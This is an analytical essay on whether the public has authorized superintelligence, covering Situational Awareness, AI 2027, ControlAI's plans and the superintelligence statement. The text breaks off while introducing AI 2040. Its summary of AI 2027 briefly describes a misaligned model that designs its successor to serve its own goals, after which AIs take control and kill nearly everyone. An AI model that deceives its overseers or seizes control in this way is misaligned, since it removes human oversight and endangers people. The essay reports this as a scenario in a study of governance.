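# Public consent and democratic authorization in plans for superintelligence

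## What would it mean for the public to authorize superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, describe as a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. When they wrote, AGI was an explicit goal of five of the world's seven most valuable companies.

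A transition plan is a published account of how the world should get safely from present AI to superintelligence, or how it should avoid building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The paper cites a statement of late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety "and strong public buy-in". This makes broad public support a condition for going ahead. Such a condition may or may not come with a procedure for finding out whether the support exists.

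The question of who gets to agree to superintelligence became pressing in 2026, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (November 2026). Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) quotes an exchange on the CBS programme 60 Minutes in which Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that "Nobody has voted on this." Amodei agreed, and when asked who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he answered "No one", but it is less clear what the public would have voted on.

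### Five decisions

"A say over AI" runs together at least five decisions:

- Whether to build superintelligence at all. Lazar and Pascal complain that public debate about AGI has dealt with guardrails and skipped this question. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies slowed or stopped by choice.
- When to build it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes to give the pace of development to a global citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate.
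- Who controls it. Anthropic has a model constitution, meaning written rules for how its AI should behave, and those rules rank the company's instructions above those of its business customers and users.
- What values it follows. As Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, observes, a team in San Francisco settled the values of a system that operates in dozens of countries.
- How to share its gains. One proposal is a "Windfall Clause", under which AI firms would bind themselves to donate part of their profits once those profits passed, say, 1% of world economic output.

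A public can have full power over one item on this list and none over another, and much of the argument about democracy and AI comes from people addressing different items. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that legitimate democratic processes need to govern AI. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the attempt to build AGI. Amodei could be sincere about how to govern the technology without answering Lovely's objection.

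The order of the questions matters too, because asking people what values a superintelligence should have assumes that someone will build one. A person who opposes building it may still have good reason to give a conditional answer ("if you must build it, make it honest"), but that answer should not be counted as consent to building it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that what is worth building, by whom and for what purposes is a political question that people in the field often treat as a technical one.

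The word "democratize" is also ambiguous. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found AI companies using it in four senses: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading its profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it. The first three amount to wider access, and only the last concerns governance. The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes citizen deliberation, also distinguishes democratizing access from democratizing governance.

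Wide access to AI can conflict with public control over it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that mainly pharmaceutical researchers need but that others could use to find new toxins. A public with real power over the tool might well bar most people from using it. They therefore hold that governance takes precedence, and that wide access is a good outcome where the affected people want it. A company that gives everyone a chatbot has democratized access without giving the public any more say in decisions about the next model.

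### Consent, authorization, consultation, accountability

Consent is agreement by the people who will bear the effects. Authorization is a binding decision to let something go ahead, made in advance by people or their representatives when they could have refused. Consultation means asking people for their views while someone else makes the decision. After-the-fact accountability means people can question, punish or reverse what someone has already done.

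The manager of a block of twenty flats might want to rent out the roof for a phone mast. If she sends the owners a questionnaire and then does what she thinks best, she has consulted them. If the building's rules require a majority of the owners to approve a mast, and they vote fourteen to six in favour, the owners have authorized it. The six who voted against it have not consented, and neither has the top-floor tenant, who sleeps under the mast and has no vote. If the manager puts up the mast without asking anyone, and the owners sack her and have it removed because it hums, they have held her to account.

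Political writers often use "consent of the governed" more loosely than this. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), the phrase covers people's ability to express their will about how they are governed, some process that makes it count, and the ability to revoke consent later. The paper argues that members of the public should be able to raise problems together once an AI system is in use. This form of accountability works as long as someone can still shut the system down. Wang warned that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself, in which case the power to shut it down would be worth little.

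Abiri praises Anthropic for publishing its reasons at length but insists that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". Flat-owners can read every page of a manager's plans for the roof without having approved them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the missing element is authorship. Law's claim to legitimacy rests on the political community writing it, while AI companies set rules in places the public does not recognize as authorizing anything.

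### The five-part test

Five questions are enough to sort most claims that the public has had its say:

1. Who decides, and which affected people have no part in it?
2. On what question, and with which options on the paper?
3. Before or after the fact?
4. With what binding force?
5. With what power to refuse, or to withdraw later?

The public or its representatives authorize a project only if they decide on the project itself in advance, their decision is binding, and they could realistically refuse. A right to withdraw makes the authorization stronger, though people sometimes authorize things they cannot undo.

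The second question needs more care than it usually gets because people disagree about what the terms mean. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that such a definition contains a judgement about which work matters. If the public approved AGI in this sense, it would not have approved a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

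### Arnstein's ladder and the Democracy Levels

The test has two main precursors. One is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which examined American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes and ranked them on eight rungs by how much power residents had over the outcome. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" residents. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let residents hear and be heard, but officials keep the decision. Arnstein calls these tokenism. Residents gain power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

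She objected that consultation gave residents no assurance that anyone would take their views into account. She cites an unpublished report by James V. Cunningham on a meeting in New Haven, where an official asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and told them that this was participation in planning. The residents had wanted to know why nobody had involved them in drawing up the proposal. Elsewhere, officials collected signatures for a neighbourhood referral centre costing $2 million a year without asking whether the neighbourhood needed one.

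Good consultation can change a plan substantially, as one of Arnstein's own examples shows. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But consultation gave the residents no means of insisting on the change.

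*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) applies this way of thinking to AI. It cites Arnstein as an influence and borrows its format from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. It starts from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, that can decide within some area without anyone's approval. It then ranks how much of that decision-making the authority has passed to a democratic process.

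| Level | What the democratic process does |
| --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Informs: the authority picks the question and interprets the answer as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies: the process produces a complete decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a route fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds: the authority has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the agreed scope |
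| L4 | Starts by itself: a preset condition triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself: democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's best-known experiment in public input at L1. A high level does not guarantee a good decision, and they warn against moving up the levels blindly, because a binding process can commit everyone to a mistake if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. They therefore also assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust.

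To apply either scale to superintelligence, we also have to specify what the public has power over. The levels apply to one domain at a time, so a company could be at L4 for the rules its model follows and L2 for whether to release it. Ovadya and colleagues, for example, place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts and L1 for its advice on broader policy, though they note that the board was not designed to be representative.

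The Democracy Levels differ from Arnstein on how the public gains power. They describe an authority handing it over, and much of the paper explains why a company might want to. Arnstein found that only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the federal Model Cities programme had shared power to any significant degree, and that in all but one of those fifteen, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. Her evidence gives some reason to doubt that companies will move far up the levels without pressure.

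### The colour of the power station

Suppose a company is building a power station outside a town without having asked the town for permission. It now invites every adult to vote on whether the outer walls should be green, grey, white or blue, and signs a contract to use the winning colour. Turnout is high, and green wins.

Suppose a company decides to build a power station, then holds a binding vote among the town's residents on what colour to paint it. The vote includes most of the people affected, but not the village downwind. Residents can reject a colour but not the station, so a vote for green authorizes only the paint. On the Democracy Levels, the choice of colour is at L3 and the station itself is at L0. It would be false for the company's brochure to describe the plant as "chosen by the community", even though every step of the vote was honest.

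If a company lets a town vote only on the colour of a new power station, the town has no say over whether it is built, even if the company offers forty more colours, pays for expert advice and recounts the ballots. Lazar and Pascal make the same point about AI companies that invite democratic input, since the companies control the agenda and decide where input is welcome. The town could authorize the station through a vote that includes the option not to build it, held before construction starts and binding on the company. The town council could also vote on that question, since representatives can authorize on the town's behalf. Either vote could authorize the station even if some residents, such as the family whose garden backs onto the site, did not consent.

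### Polls, purchases and elections

A poll is not binding, so the people who answer it cannot approve or refuse anything. They may also not know what their options are, which was Arnstein's objection to the attitude surveys of her day. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women answered without knowing what else they could ask for. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, she suggests, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A careful poll is still good evidence of how opinion divides and whether the public would be likely to grant authorization. For example, Lovely writes that people would not vote for AGI if given the chance, and polls can test that prediction.

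A Townhall writer argues that people have already voted with their wallets, calling the free market "a different form of democracy" and concluding that AI development is already democratic in this sense. Buying is voluntary, and customers have real power to withdraw by cancelling a subscription, but each withdraws only her own business. She was deciding whether an existing product was worth the price, and nobody asked her what the company should build with the money. People who never bought anything will also live with the result. Ovadya and colleagues would leave most choices about AI to individual users, but make an exception for decisions with large effects on third parties. Sales figures show that people find today's products useful, but not whether the public authorizes superintelligence.

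The same writer also argues that voters are too fearful to judge new technology and would stop progress if asked. This is an argument against seeking authorization, so it belongs to the moral dispute over whether building superintelligence needs permission. It does not support the claim that the public has already given permission.

General elections come closest to public authorization, because voters decide in advance, the result is binding, and they can remove a government. But elections decide who holds office, and voters are also weighing taxes, schools and wars. A winner who never mentioned superintelligence has no instruction from voters about it. An election does establish who may act for the public, so a legislature that voted to permit a particular project would have authorized it, even if many voters were unhappy. Representatives can still neglect the people most affected. Arnstein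 quotes Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York ghetto of 450,000 people that received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years.

A legislature that does nothing is a harder case. People may generally do what no law forbids, so a company can lawfully build superintelligence without anyone having authorized it. Lawmakers who leave the companies alone have arguably made a choice, and Lazar and Pascal do speak of a choice that societies are making "passively, by default", but such a choice involves no vote on a specific question at a particular time. A parliament that debated a ban and voted it down would have come much closer to authorizing superintelligence than one that never considered a ban.

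## Who decides in Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and other plans built around a race?

In some of the most widely read accounts of how superintelligence might arrive, the United States and China are racing to build it. In several of them, the US government takes over from the AI companies, or at least supervises them. This could bring more public authorization, since Americans elect their government but not the head of OpenAI. How much more depends on whether Congress votes on the decisions or a few officials with security clearances make them.

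### Situational Awareness and "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), he was known mainly in AI safety circles. Aschenbrenner (2024) extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to AI that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of such AIs could then make a decade of progress in a year, and he expected superintelligence by 2030.

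In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner found it absurd to think that the US government would leave superintelligence to a startup. He predicted some form of government AGI project, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems, to turn the mood in Washington "somber" around 2026 or 2027. Officials would ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

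Aschenbrenner wrote that The Project need not be literal nationalization, though it might be, and he expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would still do much of the work but would no longer be in charge. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach describes the proposal as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, which is too strong.

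In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's main argument for government control concerns the chain of command. He argues that a superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and that democratic societies have already decided that elected governments should control the military. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US government, he writes, while the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test.

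This is a good argument against letting a chief executive control a superintelligence, but a reader could accept it and still think nobody should build one yet.

### What Aschenbrenner leaves to Congress, allies and voters

Congress would fund The Project and provide checks and balances, and the Senate might confirm its key officials. Aschenbrenner mentions Senate confirmation in a footnote, where he also notes that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project and adds that "We probably shouldn't repeat that here".

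How the project is funded could matter a great deal. Suppose a President publicly asked Congress for $2 trillion to build superintelligence, and Congress debated the request for a month and voted yes. That would pass most of the five-part test, because elected representatives would have decided on the project itself, before most of the work was done, and with the power to refuse.

Other parts of the essay make such a vote less likely or less free. Aschenbrenner calls The Project inevitable and rules out simply pausing, because he thinks liberty would not survive if China got AGI first. He also expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", so Congress might face the question only after the labs had built most of the technology. Members could still vote no, but the people briefing them would say that doing so would hand the world to the Chinese Communist Party.

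Situational Awareness also describes decisions that would come after the funding, in a year when the situation changes every week. Safety measurements look ambiguous, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the AI, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation is too slow for this and compares the task to fighting a war. Whoever runs The Project would therefore decide repeatedly when to go ahead. The researchers would work under constant monitoring in a SCIF, a facility built for handling secrets, and would have less freedom to leave. He wants these measures to stop Chinese espionage, but they would also make it hard for voters to find out what they might object to.

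For allies, Situational Awareness suggests something like the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons and not to use them without each other's consent. The new pact would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries, partly because they would provide "helpful checks and balances". Governments would be checking each other, and if the pact were secret, the British or Japanese public would have no way to know what their government had agreed to. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. The US would make its offer to China once it was clear that the US would win.

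Voters have no decision to make in the chapter on The Project. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and that he wants to preserve error correction and competition between ideas. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out how The Project's checks and balances would function. Near the end he writes that for the next few years the fate of the world rests on perhaps a few hundred people who understand what is coming. He finds this scary, but his proposals would mostly move the decision from those people to officials.

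### How much of it is a prediction?

Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and it would be unfair to blame him for everything he predicts. But he also calls The Project the only sane option and says that it would be better for the government to start early. The merger of the labs and the timetable are predictions, but he recommends the security crackdown, the alliance of democracies and the Senate confirmations, so it is fair to ask who would have agreed to those three.

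By late 2026, Aschenbrenner's political predictions had a mixed record. Washington did start to talk about AGI. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and said the rogue army in it was a form of AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that members of both parties insisted the US must lead, and that one speaker compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner had also predicted "backroom Congressional briefings", and a House subcommittee later held a quiet roundtable with AI executives and academics. The questions in an account posted by Rep. Min's office ranged from AI-made pornography to AI that might refuse military orders, so members were not all focused on the question Aschenbrenner expected to be on everybody's minds.

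Funding was far below the scale he predicted. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* reported a $9 billion plan to buy computing power for American intelligence agencies, which is less than 1% of $1 trillion. The administration had begun releasing about $800 million from other budgets before Congress approved the full sum. The leading labs were still separate companies, and The Project as he described it did not exist. His window runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to call that prediction wrong.

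### AI 2027 is a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs speed up AI research until they produce superintelligence. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown".

*AI 2027* is intended as a forecast, though critics could easily misread it as a plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they hope "what we depict does not come to pass". Their recommendations are quite different from the scenario and appear in the later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a call for an international deal and a verified slowdown.

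Eli Lifland and his co-authors did not think that every detail of AI 2027 was likely. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. At publication, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

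The scenario is weak evidence about what will happen in any given month. I think it is better evidence that well-informed people, trying to guess honestly how the decision would be made, did not guess that the public would make it.

### How the decision gets made in the story

| When | What the company and the White House do | What everyone else knows or can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon begins contracting directly with OpenBrain | The contract is public, but OpenBrain does not draw attention to it; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
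| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, in-house | About 200 staff and 50 officials know what it can do, along with Chinese spies |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2; the President considers nationalizing OpenBrain and holds off | Congress and the courts are too slow, divided or uninformed to step in |
| May 2027 | The President and his advisers have seen an early Agent-3 | Allies are "out of the loop" |
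| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a smaller model | 60% of the public disapproves of OpenBrain and 25% approves; rival companies ask for regulation and fail |
| August 2027 | The White House concentrates on beating China | The public gets job training and unemployment insurance; close allies get limited access to Agent-3 |
| October 2027 | The government and OpenBrain set up an Oversight Committee | A leak to the press has revealed that the newest model, Agent-4, may be out of control |

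In AI 2027, the fifty officials who know about Agent-2 in January come from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency and the AI Safety Institute. They all work for the executive branch, so Congress learns about Agent-2 later than Chinese intelligence does.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". When the President considers nationalizing the company, he defers to advisers from the tech industry, who tell him that it would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. In July, OpenBrain has "enough buy-in from the President" to defeat its rivals' push for regulation. OpenBrain needs only the President's buy-in, whereas the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence made strong public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban.

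In AI 2027, public opinion affects White House policy but not whether the project continues. Officials know that AI is deeply unpopular, and they respond with job training and unemployment insurance. They don't stop the project because they believe that stopping means losing to China.

Britain is in a similar position. OpenBrain promised to share models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. The British government therefore learns nothing about the models OpenBrain uses only internally, which by this stage are the ones that matter.

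Congress also has less leverage in AI 2027 than in Situational Awareness, where the Project needs trillions of dollars from Congress. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has already spent $100 billion on datacenters by late 2025, and when it needs official supervision, it can get it through a Pentagon contract. If private investors pay for superintelligence, Congress can't stop the project by withholding funds. It would have to pass a law, which is much harder than declining to pass a budget.

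### The Oversight Committee

In AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials manages the project. It is created by an amendment to the existing Pentagon contract, not by a statute. Nobody elects its members to the committee, though some of them answer to an elected President.

In AI 2027, a committee has to decide what to do about Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than the ones its makers intended. The committee can keep using Agent-4 with some quick fixes, or restrict it and investigate.

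In the race ending, the committee keeps going. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and humans gradually hand over control to AIs that eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up a few months of its lead to rebuild with models whose reasoning humans can read. The government also brings rival companies' computing power into the project. Those companies' leaders cooperate and get places in the merged organization. The new models turn out to be safe, and OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that follows instructions.

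The two endings differ enormously for the people living through them, but the same committee decides in both, and both end with superintelligence. On the five-part test, the deciders are a small group of officials and executives. They decide how to handle one dangerous model, after that model already exists. Their decision binds the company. The rest of the world has no power to refuse, and in the race ending it soon loses the power to withdraw.

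The good ending also leaves the committee with enormous power. OpenBrain rewrites the model's rules so that formal orders from the committee outrank those of any individual project leader. This protects everyone else from a single rogue executive but leaves them dependent on the committee as a whole. The group behind the scenario has since called this extreme concentration of power a less-than-desirable part of the ending. It also estimated a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator, assuming humans avoid an AI takeover.

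Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine how an insider might justify seizing control. A President tells himself that the AIs currently answer to a chief executive and that "Nobody voted for him." He will start with an executive order to restore democratic authority and work out a longer-term solution later. Anderson Cooper made much the same complaint to Amodei, and it is fair. But being elected does not give a President the public's permission to take personal command of a superintelligence, because voters chose him to run the executive branch for four years under laws he cannot rewrite alone.

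Elections still matter in the slowdown ending. The notes suggest that if some members of Congress wanted to seize power, others might be able to delay them until the next election. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect the public to find out eventually how much power the committee has, because cheap AI would help people investigate who runs their country. They would count it as subverting democracy if the committee permanently denied people access to honest AI to hide its power. These are hopes for accountability after the fact, and they depend on the people in control of a superintelligence allowing an election to constrain them.

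### Other proposals for the race

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an expert body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

This procedure is better than most of what AI 2027 depicts. The Commission published its advice to Congress, which could accept, change or ignore it. If Congress openly passed such a programme, American voters' representatives would have authorized it, but people in other countries would have had no part in the decision.

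Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected rivals to see a secret American crash programme as a threat and respond. They proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which great powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on datacenters.

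Unlike The Project and OpenBrain, this gives somebody outside the project a real power to refuse. The Chinese government could in effect veto an American superintelligence, and the American government could veto a Chinese one. The veto is strange from a democratic point of view, because military and intelligence officials would exercise it, and neither Americans nor Chinese citizens elected the Chinese officials. It might still give the public time to decide something, if the threats worked and did not start a war.

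Before publishing its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the White House asked for public comments and received more than 10,000. The President had already signed an order making American dominance in AI national policy, so the public was consulted only on how to pursue that goal. Officials were free to disregard the comments.

### Did Congress authorize the atomic bomb?

Aschenbrenner and the Commission both invoke the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner is nearly right that Congress did not know about it. The Roosevelt administration paid for the early work with funds it already controlled, and later put requests for money in the War Department's budget under headings that did not mention a bomb. The project cost about $2 billion in total.

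In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders what the Manhattan Project's money was for, and officials briefed a few senators that June. These leaders agreed to get the funds approved without telling their colleagues the purpose. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the project in 1943 and dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He got a full briefing only after he became President in April 1945.

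Congress therefore funded the bomb without authorizing it, at least in the sense of the five-part test, because most members did not know what the money was for.

The few leaders who knew about the project are a harder case. They were elected, and they could have objected before anyone used the weapon. But the project was more than two years old by then, and their colleagues had not chosen them to make this decision on everyone's behalf.

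I think the war justified much of the secrecy around the atomic bomb. Defenders of that secrecy can argue that Congress had declared war and expected the President to win it, so members had delegated the choice of weapons, and that they could not have debated this one in public without alerting Germany. The argument does not transfer well to superintelligence, because Congress has not declared war on China and a failure could kill the Americans the project was meant to protect. Congress first legislated openly on the control of atomic energy in 1946, the year after the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It might not get a similar chance with superintelligence if the first system escaped control or gave its owners a permanent advantage.

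A future project could keep its methods secret and still ask Congress for permission. Congress could vote on whether the country should build a superintelligence without knowing the AI's design or the datacenter's location, as long as the bill named superintelligence as the purpose of the funding and enough members understood what that meant.

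## Who decides in plans to delay or ban superintelligence?

Several groups have published plans in which governments hold back superintelligence, either for a set period or until someone shows that it would be safe. How much say such a plan gives the public depends on both who would impose the limit and who could lift it.

In March 1980, Swedes voted on nuclear power in an advisory referendum. All three options on the ballot meant giving it up, at different speeds, and parliament then decided to close every reactor by 2010. In 2010, most of the reactors were still running, and parliament voted 174 to 172, without holding a second referendum, to let companies build new ones in their place.

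Sweden could have returned to its old policy a year later. A country that lifts a ban on superintelligence may not be able to reverse that decision, so it matters even more who makes it.

### A Narrow Path

ControlAI, a campaign group that began its lobbying in Britain, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. It assumed that advanced AI could cause human extinction and looked for a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years, with countries acting together. The plan has three phases:

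- Phase 0, "Safety": countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control.
- Phase 1, "Stability": international institutions keep those limits in place when governments fall out with each other or somebody tries to build superintelligence in secret.
- Phase 2, "Flourishing": scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that humanity can have transformative AI under its control.

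ControlAI addresses its plan to policymakers. National governments and legislatures would impose the first limits, and states would then make binding agreements with each other. The public would take part through its representatives, as it does with most laws.

ControlAI's plan is less clear about who would approve transformative AI later. ControlAI wants the measures to last at least twenty years, so they would not lapse automatically in 2044. Someone would have to decide that the science of Phase 2 had gone far enough. ControlAI's goal of AI "under human control" does not settle who that is, since AI controlled by a dozen officials with a reliable off switch would also meet it. If a scientific body made the decision, an expert finding would end a ban that the public had obtained through parliament.

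The 20-year horizon is also hard to reconcile with regular elections. Britain has to hold a general election at least every five years, and no parliament can bind the next one, so about four newly elected parliaments could each repeal a purely British ban. Children born in the year it passed would be old enough to vote before the 20 years were up. ControlAI wants international institutions partly so that the limits do not collapse under pressure, but institutions that can withstand a geopolitical rivalry can also withstand a change of government at home, which takes some power away from future voters. In ControlAI's favour, a single country that dropped out and built superintelligence would endanger billions of people who had no vote in its elections.

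### What the Direct Institutional Plan gives the public

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out two steps for getting policies against superintelligence passed. The first is to design the policies, which would also cover the technologies that lead to superintelligence. The second is to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process", including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and convince them to take a stance. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. ControlAI defines superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which is a much higher bar than outperforming humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban on automated AI research would probably stop companies well before they reached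 that level.

In a pilot campaign in Britain, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties publicly backed ControlAI in under three months. They were over a third of those it had briefed, but the House of Commons alone has 650 members. The pilot is good evidence that a briefing can persuade a lawmaker, though those who agreed to meet ControlAI may have been easier to persuade than the rest.

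The result of this campaign could be democratic. If Parliament openly debated and passed a ban on superintelligence, elected representatives would have made a binding decision in advance, after a real chance to say no. That is far more than the public gets in AI 2027. The campaign is also open to anyone, since ControlAI invites citizens and organizations to run it independently in their own countries.

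Convincing lawmakers is different from asking the public. In its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI has already chosen both the question and its preferred answer, and it asks ordinary people to pass that answer on to lawmakers. The plan offers nothing to people who want superintelligence built, although they can write to the same members of parliament, as can the AI companies. This is ordinary advocacy of the kind every democracy relies on, and it may lead to a public decision, but it is not itself one. Because the plan targets ministers and civil servants as well as legislators, it could in principle succeed through regulations that a legislature never debates.

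ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan does not specify who could lift its ban on superintelligence. Without a treaty, in most democracies that power would belong by default to the legislature that passed the ban. Licensing complicates this a little, because a regulator decides case by case how far companies may go and could approve a long series of slightly stronger systems without a new vote in parliament. The outright ban on superintelligence would end that series at some point, but officials would have to judge where.

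### Who would measure "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the one-sentence statement and comments from organizers and signatories. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, by which they mean AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. They say the prohibition should not be lifted before there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

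Governments would presumably impose the prohibition. The Statement goes further than ControlAI's plan by making public support a separate condition for lifting it. The ban would stay until AI scientists agreed that a design was safe and the public was also willing to lift it.

The Statement does not specify who would measure buy-in, in which countries, or what level counts as strong, so it could not settle a dispute over whether the condition had been met. Suppose a 2038 poll found 58% of Americans, 71% of Indians and 35% of Germans in favour of going ahead. An American president could announce that the public had bought in, because a majority of Americans had. A German chancellor, citing the same Statement, could answer that nobody may impose the risk on a country that rejects it.

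The organizers' comments suggest that they were thinking of polls. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity whether this was OK. "We did", he said, "and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had commissioned one national poll in the United States, in which 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety. A poll of Americans is a reasonable basis for telling American politicians that their voters are worried, but a poor one for telling the world that humanity has agreed to something. The organizers would surely object if OpenAI used such a poll to claim humanity's agreement.

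Signatories also explained the Statement in ways that give the public different roles. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said that the public needs "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future", which treats buy-in as important in its own right. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that description, good safety evidence would seem to be enough, and it is unclear what buy-in adds. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, so it is hard to see what would persuade him to support lifting the ban. The one-sentence Statement could probably attract a coalition this broad only because it was vague.

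Someone who wants superintelligence built soon might object that the condition amounts to a permanent ban, since opponents can always ask for more support than there is. That would be a fair complaint about a law, but a public statement is meant to show how many people share a position, and the details can come later. A government that adopted the statement would have to fill in those details, and whoever did so would hold much of the power over whether the ban ended. A threshold of 51% in one poll would be easy to reach after a good year for AI medicine, while a requirement for 60% in every country with more than ten million people could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

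A more basic difficulty is that buy-in is a state of opinion. The public can come to accept something without ever having decided on it, as people do with a motorway once it is built. Companies could also try to produce buy-in with advertising or free products. A vote would be open to the same influences, but it would have a date, a question and a count, and voters would know that something depended on their answer. A vote would satisfy the Statement, which does not require one. The Statement also makes no provision for the public changing its mind after the ban ends.

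### Plan A: an election and then a deal

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier AI 2027. It presents its proposal, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China agree to stop racing, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030.

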